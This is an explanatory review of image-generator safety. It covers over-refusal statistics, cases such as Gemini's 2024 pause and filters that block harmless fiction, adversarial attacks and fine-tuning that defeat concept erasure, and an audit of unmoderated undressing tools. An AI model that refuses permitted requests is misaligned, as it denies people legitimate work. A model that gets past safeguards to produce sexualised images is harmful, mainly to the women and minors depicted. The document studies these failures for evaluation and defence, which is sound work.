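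Gemini also wrote harmful versions of 1,785 prompts. The table gives averages over the nine categories. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the model refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
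| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

DALL·E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as it did through its API, which developers use to call the model from their own software. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public. Whatever the reason, a refusal rate measures how a particular product behaves, and the same generator may refuse more or less often in another product.

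Refusal rates also depended on the type of filter. FLUX1.1 Pro, which checks finished images, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. Among prompts about illegal activities, both FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless ones than of the harmful ones. One refused prompt was for a video-game scene about smuggling heroin, while a realistic version of the same scene was allowed. This suggests that something other than harmfulness triggered the filters.

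These rates don't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to cause wrongful refusals. They also ran FLUX at its lowest safety tolerance, which should be its strictest setting. Some of the refusals may also have correctly blocked harmful pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing, and the vision-language models judged 10.8% of its pictures for the "harmless" prompts to be harmful.

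### Does safety require more refusals?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between responding safely to harmful prompts and accepting harmless ones. Across the systems and four broad groups of categories, safer systems also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But their averages include clear exceptions, such as DALL·E 3, which through the API refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones.

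*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 language models. The result may not apply to image generators, but it is consistent with some models making fewer of both errors than others. Moving the threshold of one filter always reduces one error and increases the other, but a better filter can reduce both. A developer who defends a high refusal rate as necessary for safety should therefore have to show that no better filter was available.

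Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce refusals by having Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts. For prompts related to illegal activities, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so users would often have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for instead of a refusal. *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes editing the finished picture instead. GuardPaint makes similar edits during generation.

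### Newer systems

OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs have since replaced the generators in that test. Dai and colleagues tested successors to those models, although their study was about stereotypes rather than refusals. Their neutral prompts describe ordinary scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of these prompts and Nano Banana 2 for 21.2%. Most failures were on prompts about race, religion and professions, but those make up about two-thirds of the benchmark. Some failures may have been technical faults rather than refusals.

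*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the kind of fiction that filters wrongly block.

Other results suggest that current systems refuse too little. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators on requests for pictures that aren't overtly harmful but would help someone do harm. GPT Image 2 refused the most, but still only 5.4% of the requests. The same generator can evidently be too strict about a fictional hospital and too lenient about a picture that helps someone do harm, so calling a system strict or lenient in general makes little sense.

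Refusals also depend on language and region. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China written in simplified Chinese and 52% of those about Ukraine written in Ukrainian, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only after up to 25 failed attempts, so chance can't explain the gap. Imagen 3 generated images for all of the prompts.

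### Why Google paused Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini app, Google stopped the app from making pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people when a prompt named no particular group, so that a request for football players, for example, would produce players of more than one ethnicity.

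The tuning did not account for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly inappropriate, such as those for historical scenes, so the app produced inaccurate pictures. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

The inaccurate pictures were silent alterations, so a count of refusals would have missed them. Google didn't say whether it had changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing.

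Applying one correction to every prompt was a mistake, but the original aim was reasonable. Two and a half years later, Dai and colleagues still found that all four generators they tested leaned towards stereotypes when prompts didn't specify otherwise. Their prompts came from scenes where Qwen-Image already showed stereotypes, which exaggerates the problem, but GPT Image 2 scored even higher for stereotyping than Qwen-Image.

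Google's language models also became over-cautious again. In its report on *Gemini 2.5*, Google acknowledges that the 2.0 models refused many kinds of harmless requests, and adds that making their successors more willing to answer can affect automated safety scores even when staff find few serious violations. A team that tracks only the violation rate will tend to undo such improvements.

### OpenAI's choices in 2025

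In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained why the company had made its rules for GPT-4o's image generation more permissive. She wrote that staff tend to forbid too much because they can easily imagine how people might misuse a feature but rarely think about the good uses that a ban prevents. She also argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what people may create.

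Earlier models had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. OpenAI then asked staff to distinguish their own discomfort from the potential for real harm. It also worked on better ways to detect the misuse of hateful symbols, instead of banning them outright.

The opt-out list for public figures meant the company did not have to judge who was important enough to protect, but the people depicted have to know the list exists and opt out themselves. Sora 2 later reversed this default with an opt-in rule. The argument about unseen benefits also applies to unseen harms, because someone humiliated by a fake picture is as absent from the company's discussions as the artist whose work a ban prevents.

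Developers have complained that OpenAI is still too strict. In *API Issue*, a thread on the company's forum, several write that the API refuses prompts that ChatGPT accepts, such as one for a woman getting ready for a party. According to one error message, a check on the finished picture found sexual content, which is a more informative explanation than Google's "UNKNOWN". The thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people with no problem seldom post, and one participant who uses only the API hadn't experienced it. The pattern is also the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found for DALL·E 3, so a proper comparison of the API and ChatGPT would be useful.

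### Limits that each user sets

If people disagree about what is acceptable, a developer could let each user choose. Lei and colleagues built a version of this, called personalised safety alignment, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They simulated 1,000 users with different ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and had a language model infer which of seven content categories each user would want to ban.

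Training uses pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, as in ordinary preference optimisation, but the preferred picture depends on the user:

$$(x^+, x^-) = \begin{cases}(\text{safe},\ \text{unsafe}) & \text{if the user bans the concept}\\ (\text{unsafe},\ \text{safe}) & \text{if the user allows it}\end{cases}$$

An adapter adds the user's profile to the attention layers, so each layer computes $A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{user}}$ instead of only the prompt's contribution, $A_{\text{text}}$. Each profile takes up 16 kilobytes.

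On Lei and colleagues' own prompts, classifiers flagged 58% of SDXL's pictures as inappropriate. With the adapter, they flagged 39% for the most permissive of five test profiles and 10% for the strictest. A language model rated 68% of the adapter's pictures as respecting the user's limits, compared with 57% for the best alternative, which rewrote the prompts.

Lei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not resemble real ones, that inferring limits from someone's religion or health risks stereotyping, and that people who see only what suits them may end up in "visual echo chambers". They recommend asking users about their limits directly, and their results support this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an adapter that received only the user's personal details respected the limits 38% of the time, while one that received only the list of banned categories did so 51% of the time. They also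 want a fixed minimum standard that blocks material such as child sexual abuse imagery for every user.

That minimum would have to cover much more. Lei and colleagues include hate and harassment among the seven categories that users can switch off, yet harassment usually harms someone other than the user. Personal settings suit material that mainly affects the viewer, such as gore in fiction, but they can't replace the consent of a person in the picture.

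### What developers could report

OpenAI published over-refusal rates for GPT-4o's image generation, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 include none. The 2.5 card gives the share of prompts blocked, but that figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together.

A developer would need people to label a large random sample of real requests against its written policy to determine whether a system refuses too much. If a new version raised the over-refusal rate from 0.4% (GPT-4o's rate on realistic prompts) to 0.6%, the developer would need about 20,000 permitted requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even a 0.4% rate matters at OpenAI's scale, since it would mean 16 million wrongful refusals in 4 billion requests.

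The developer should report missed violations and wrongful blocks for each category and language, measured on the same version of the system at the same thresholds. It should also report the share of real requests that are harmful. A second set of difficult prompts, like those in *OVERT*, would show where the filters go wrong. People would also have to compare delivered pictures with the original requests, because a silently altered picture counts as a success in a refusal log.

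## Whether safety survives adversarial prompts and further training

A generator can handle ordinary requests well and still fail against someone determined to defeat its safeguards. They can send adversarial prompts to a system the developer runs or, if the weights are public, download the model and train it further. Safety against each attack needs separate evidence, because a defence against one may not work against the other. A filter around the generator doesn't protect a downloaded copy, and further training can undo safety training in the weights.

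### What defence papers claim and what re-tests find

Park and colleagues reported that DUO, their preference-training method, kept nudity out of nearly 90% of images in each of three adversarial tests. Two of the tests used existing sets of 95 and 200 prompts from other researchers, which had not been adapted to DUO. In the third, the adversary could read the model's weights and adapt to them. DUO's images in that test were completely corrupted, which counted as a success because a detector found no nudity in them. Park and colleagues infer that defending against this kind of adversary requires completely removing the model's internal features for a concept, rather than only disconnecting the concept from its usual prompts.

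Park and colleagues also chose DUO's settings from the results of these tests. They recommend $\beta = 500$ against people who can only send prompts, and $\beta = 250$, which lets training change the model more, against people who have the weights. Choosing a setting this way slightly inflates the published score, as reporting the best of 20 checkpoints would. They warn that new attacks may still get past DUO and advise developers to combine it with data filtering or output checks.

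Older methods have done badly in other researchers' tests. Park and colleagues found ESD, UCE and SPM easy to circumvent in the same tests they ran on DUO, despite Gandikota and colleagues' claims for ESD. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erasure methods with text prompts and two other kinds of diffusion model input. It concluded that the methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image and do not fully remove the concept. Yousaf and colleagues found AlignGuard much less resistant to adversarial prompts than their own method, SAGE.

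All of these testers had a stake in the results. Park and Yousaf had competing methods, and *M-ErasureBench* proposes its own add-on. Researchers tend to set up their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the exact gaps between methods are uncertain. But several groups have found similar weaknesses, and careless set-up is unlikely to explain all of them.

Many claims of robustness also cover only a small part of a content policy. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) reports strong resistance to four published attacks, but only for nudity, because some of the attacks supply prompts for nothing else. The paper also applied its method to copyrighted characters. A detector still found them in 10% of images after erasure, and the paper did not test whether adversarial prompts would raise that figure. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) improves on this by adding paraphrased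 prompts and neighbouring concepts to its tests, but its three adversarial attacks all date from 2023, so anyone designing a defence in 2026 has had years to study them.

### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that fixed sets of prompts can overestimate robustness, because erased concepts still appear in response to indirect or adversarial requests. A small example shows how large the difference can be. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

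$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a system produces a violative image 1% of the time on a fixed set of test prompts, because 5% of the prompts produce one a fifth of the time and the other 95% never do. The table shows the chance of getting at least one violative image.

| Attempts | A new random prompt each time | One random prompt, repeated | A prompt known to work one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 20% |
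| 10 | 10% | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% | almost 100% |

A user who repeats one prompt gains little, because that prompt probably never works. But a user who varies their prompts and remembers what worked needs 100 attempts on average for the first violative image and only about five for each one after that. The fixed test doesn't capture this difference, because its result is 1% in both cases.

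Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 pictures for each prompt and found that real prompts vary in this way. A company that runs its own model can at least make repeated attempts harder, for example by suspending accounts, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

### Two findings about the same generators

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Images 2.5 generally did as well as Images 2.0 or better in its adversarial test, and that the few small regressions were not statistically significant. According to EURweb, the AI security company White Circle reported that autumn that its automated attacks produced nudity in 7.8% of attempts on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. The rate was 20.7% on Google's Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% on Nano Banana 2.

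Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) applied a single figure, 13%, to OpenAI's image generators in general. In EURweb's list, only DALL·E 3, an older model, has a rate close to that, at 13.3%.

OpenAI and White Circle could both be right, because their tests differed in at least four ways.

OpenAI gave every model the same prompts, and in its system card it limits its findings to "a fixed adversarial test set". White Circle searched automatically for prompts that worked, so it could find weaknesses that OpenAI's set didn't cover. But a longer or luckier search on the newer models would make them look worse, and it's unclear from the news reports whether White Circle put the same effort into each model.

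**Content.** White Circle tested only nudity, while OpenAI's overall figures cover nine categories. On sexual content alone, OpenAI found fewer unsafe images from Flare than from Images 2.0, which is the opposite of White Circle's result, but the difference is probably only two images against four. A sample that small could easily miss a regression. Suppose Flare had failed on the same four prompts as Images 2.0 and on five others. Its failure rate would have more than doubled, much as White Circle reported, yet OpenAI's significance test would give

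$$p = 2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$$

This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so OpenAI would still have found no significant regression.

**Success criteria.** White Circle counted an attempt as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. A 7.8% success rate therefore means that between 2.6% and 7.8% of individual images broke the rules, depending on whether one image or all three did so in each successful attempt. For GPT-Image-2, the range is 1.1% to 3.3%. The ranges overlap slightly, so the share of violating images may not have risen, though that is unlikely. The judging also differed, as White Circle calibrated its criteria against human reviewers, while OpenAI used automated labels based on its own policy and admits that those labels may contain errors.

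White Circle sent its prompts through a public API, according to Infobae, while OpenAI tested what it calls its end-to-end safety system. The API and ChatGPT may apply different checks, as they seemed to with DALL·E 3. Filters also change over time, and White Circle tested the newer models after finishing its original study.

White Circle suggests two explanations for its results, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. White Circle has proved neither, but the first fits other evidence, such as Friedrich and colleagues' finding that newer generators produce a higher share of unsafe outputs. Outsiders could hardly test the second without knowing how a company divides its staff and computing.

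White Circle wants governments to require independent testing, which might bring work to a company like White Circle. OpenAI has an interest in favourable results. Watson reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially responded when the news site Ars Technica asked about the findings. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a White Circle engineer, said that safety tests for image generators lack agreed minimum standards. The disagreement over Images 2.5 supports him. Such results also date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for Images 2.6, which neither test covered.

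### How harmless fine-tuning can bring content back

Many people fine-tune a generator to draw their products or imitate a particular style, with no wish to defeat its safety training. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that such fine-tuning can still bring back content that a safety method had suppressed. This can happen with very few training steps or pictures, and the effect is stronger when the pictures resemble the suppressed content. The paper points out that this affects companies that sell fine-tuning as a service as well as users with the weights on their own computers. Such a company may keep its weights private and still give a customer a less safe model than either intended.

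The toy layer used earlier to explain UCE shows how this can happen. Erasure changed its weights from (2, 1) to (0, 1), so the response to the unsafe request, (1, 0), fell from 2 to 0 and the response to a related harmless one, (0.8, 0.6), from 2.2 to 0.6. Suppose a user then trains the layer on harmless pictures until the harmless response is back at 2.2. Training on a request moves the weights in the direction of that request, so they become

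$$(0,\,1) + 1.6 \times (0.8,\,0.6) = (1.28,\,1.96)$$

The response to the unsafe request is now 1.28, nearly two-thirds of what it was before erasure, although the user never trained on that request. If the harmless request is less closely related, say (0.28, 0.96), the same procedure restores the unsafe response to only 0.16.

In the example, the user's training changed the weights only because erasure had moved the response to the related harmless request away from 2.2. A safety method that protects related subjects may therefore last longer through further training, as well as leaving the model able to draw better pictures. This is only a hypothesis, and real fine-tuning always changes the weights somewhat, because users train on pictures that the model doesn't already draw well.

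Filtering the training data doesn't prevent the problem either, since harmless fine-tuning undid much of the filter's effect in *No Safe Dose*.

### Defences meant to last

There is much less published evidence on whether defences survive further training than on whether they withstand hostile prompts. Even in the strictest test of DUO, the adversary could read the model's weights but not retrain them. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers apply DUO before releasing a model's weights, but their tests don't show how much of its effect would remain after users trained the model on their own pictures.

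*No Safe Dose* provides one of the few useful numbers. After a short round of fine-tuning, the model with SafeCLIP kept about nine-tenths of its safety advantage over the model with T5-Gemma, although both became less safe. A likely reason is that the training changed the denoising network but not the encoder. Protection in a component that users seldom retrain may therefore hold up quite well in ordinary use, but not against a user who wants to remove it.

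Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have more options than developers who publish their weights. They can refuse training images that break their policy, test every customised model before the customer receives it, and keep filters on the finished model.

Deliberate retraining is common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined how people use Hugging Face and Civitai, two large model-sharing platforms, to distribute generators that imitate real people. It analysed the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of downloadable models. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for intimate images, in violation of the platforms' terms. Making such a model took little time and no special equipment. The study does not show whether safety training in the original models slowed people down.

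A model's description isn't a reliable guide to its safety. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han and colleagues (2026) tested publicly shared generators and found some that seemed harmless but whose risks appeared only under systematic evaluation. They reported the high-risk cases to Hugging Face. Some developers may not have known what their models could generate. That would fit the findings on harmless fine-tuning, but a base model with little safety training would produce the same result.

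### Nine image editors and one plain request

Adversarial prompts and further training are threats to safety only where there are safeguards to defeat. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, where users can run models in the browser through demonstration pages called Spaces. The audit describes three tests.

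For the first, they identified the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking on 25 June. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person. Seven complied, without any retraining. The ranking was by "relevance", although some news reports call these the nine most popular models. Nine models are also too few for a precise estimate. If they had been a random sample, the true share of such models that comply could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

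For the second test, a language model reviewed the source code of nearly 500 of the most-liked Spaces that produce images or video. It found output checks in 3% of them, mostly the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures. This review would miss safety training inside a model and might miss checks by an outside service that a Space calls, but the first test makes it unlikely that such hidden protection is widespread.

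Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests for a week and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture, and in 95% of those cases the person was a woman. A minor was the target in 6.7% of all sexual requests. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so rules that protect public figures would have covered few of the victims.

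These Spaces may have attracted an unusual group of users. Any mainstream product can remove a background, but ChatGPT and Gemini have safeguards against undressing people, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Users who want to undress people therefore have a reason to go elsewhere.

The usual objection to strict filters, that they refuse too many harmless requests, is weak for tools like these because so many requests are harmful. About 61% of requests here (0.73 × 0.83) sought to undress or sexualise someone. In the earlier invented example, 92% of the middle filter's blocks were wrong because only one request in 1,000 was harmful. At the 61% share, fewer than 1% of the same filter's blocks would be wrong.

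### Who adds the safeguards when the weights are public

The audit shows what can happen when safety depends on checks outside the model's weights and nobody has to add them. The model's developer can leave the checks to the author of the Space, who can leave them to the platform. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, but the policy alone doesn't stop a model from generating it.

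According to Wired, Hugging Face has acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. Wired also reported the company as saying that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan repeated both statements in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. She asked the company which technical limits it meant and how many such tools it had removed.

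Bouchaud has argued that Hugging Face could filter prompts and outputs. AI Forensics has also built a prototype that instead tests whether a Space can produce such images, and it found some that could, according to an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). This suggests that the platform could find the worst tools without filtering everything, although the update doesn't report how many the prototype missed or wrongly flagged. The result doesn't refute Hugging Face's claim, because checking each Space from time to time is a different task from checking every request.

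Legal pressure may matter more than persuasion. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation wants developers to build protection into the generators themselves and test them before release. The audit partly supports that demand. Safety training would at least have applied in every Space that used an unmodified model, whether or not the Space's author cared, and plain requests are the easiest for it to handle. But the audit didn't test how much protection would remain after someone retrained such a model.

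### Tests that would settle each question

To learn whether a product's safeguards are becoming harder to bypass with hostile prompts, an independent tester would have to run the same tests on each new version. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) comes close to this, but only for a single point in time. It applies one protocol, with standard benchmarks and adversarial tests, to seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5.

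The tester should compare versions on a fixed set of prompts and also on new prompts adapted to each version, with the same number of attempts for each version. The results should show how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, separately for each category and for the API and the consumer product. A tester needs about 400 independent attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 3.3% to 7.8%, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

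White Circle's claim would be well supported if a second group, using its own prompts, also found that the newer versions failed more often. If tests of that size found no increase in failures even with adapted prompts, OpenAI's interpretation would be better. Neither result would show that a product is safe in absolute terms. That would require the attack success rate after 100 adapted attempts to stay close to zero over several releases, at least for sexual images of real people.

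To test whether safety training survives harmless fine-tuning, researchers need a copy of the model from before its safety training and one from after. They would fine-tune both on the same ordinary collections, such as portraits, landscapes and product photographs, and repeat each run several times. The gap between the two copies' rates of unsafe output is a better measure than the rise in the safety-trained copy alone, because fine-tuning may make any model less safe. If the safety-trained copy kept most of its advantage on every collection, its safety training would be durable enough for ordinary users.

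Testing whether safety training survives deliberate retraining requires a third copy of the model, trained from scratch on data without the concept. People who hold the weights can teach even that copy to draw the concept, so safety training can't reasonably be expected to do better. Researchers would measure how much training each copy needs before it draws the concept reliably. They could use a breed of dog as a stand-in to avoid producing forbidden images. If the safety-trained copy needed about as much training as the third copy, the safety method would have removed the concept about as well as any method could, but if it needed only a hundredth as much, most of the concept would still have been there.
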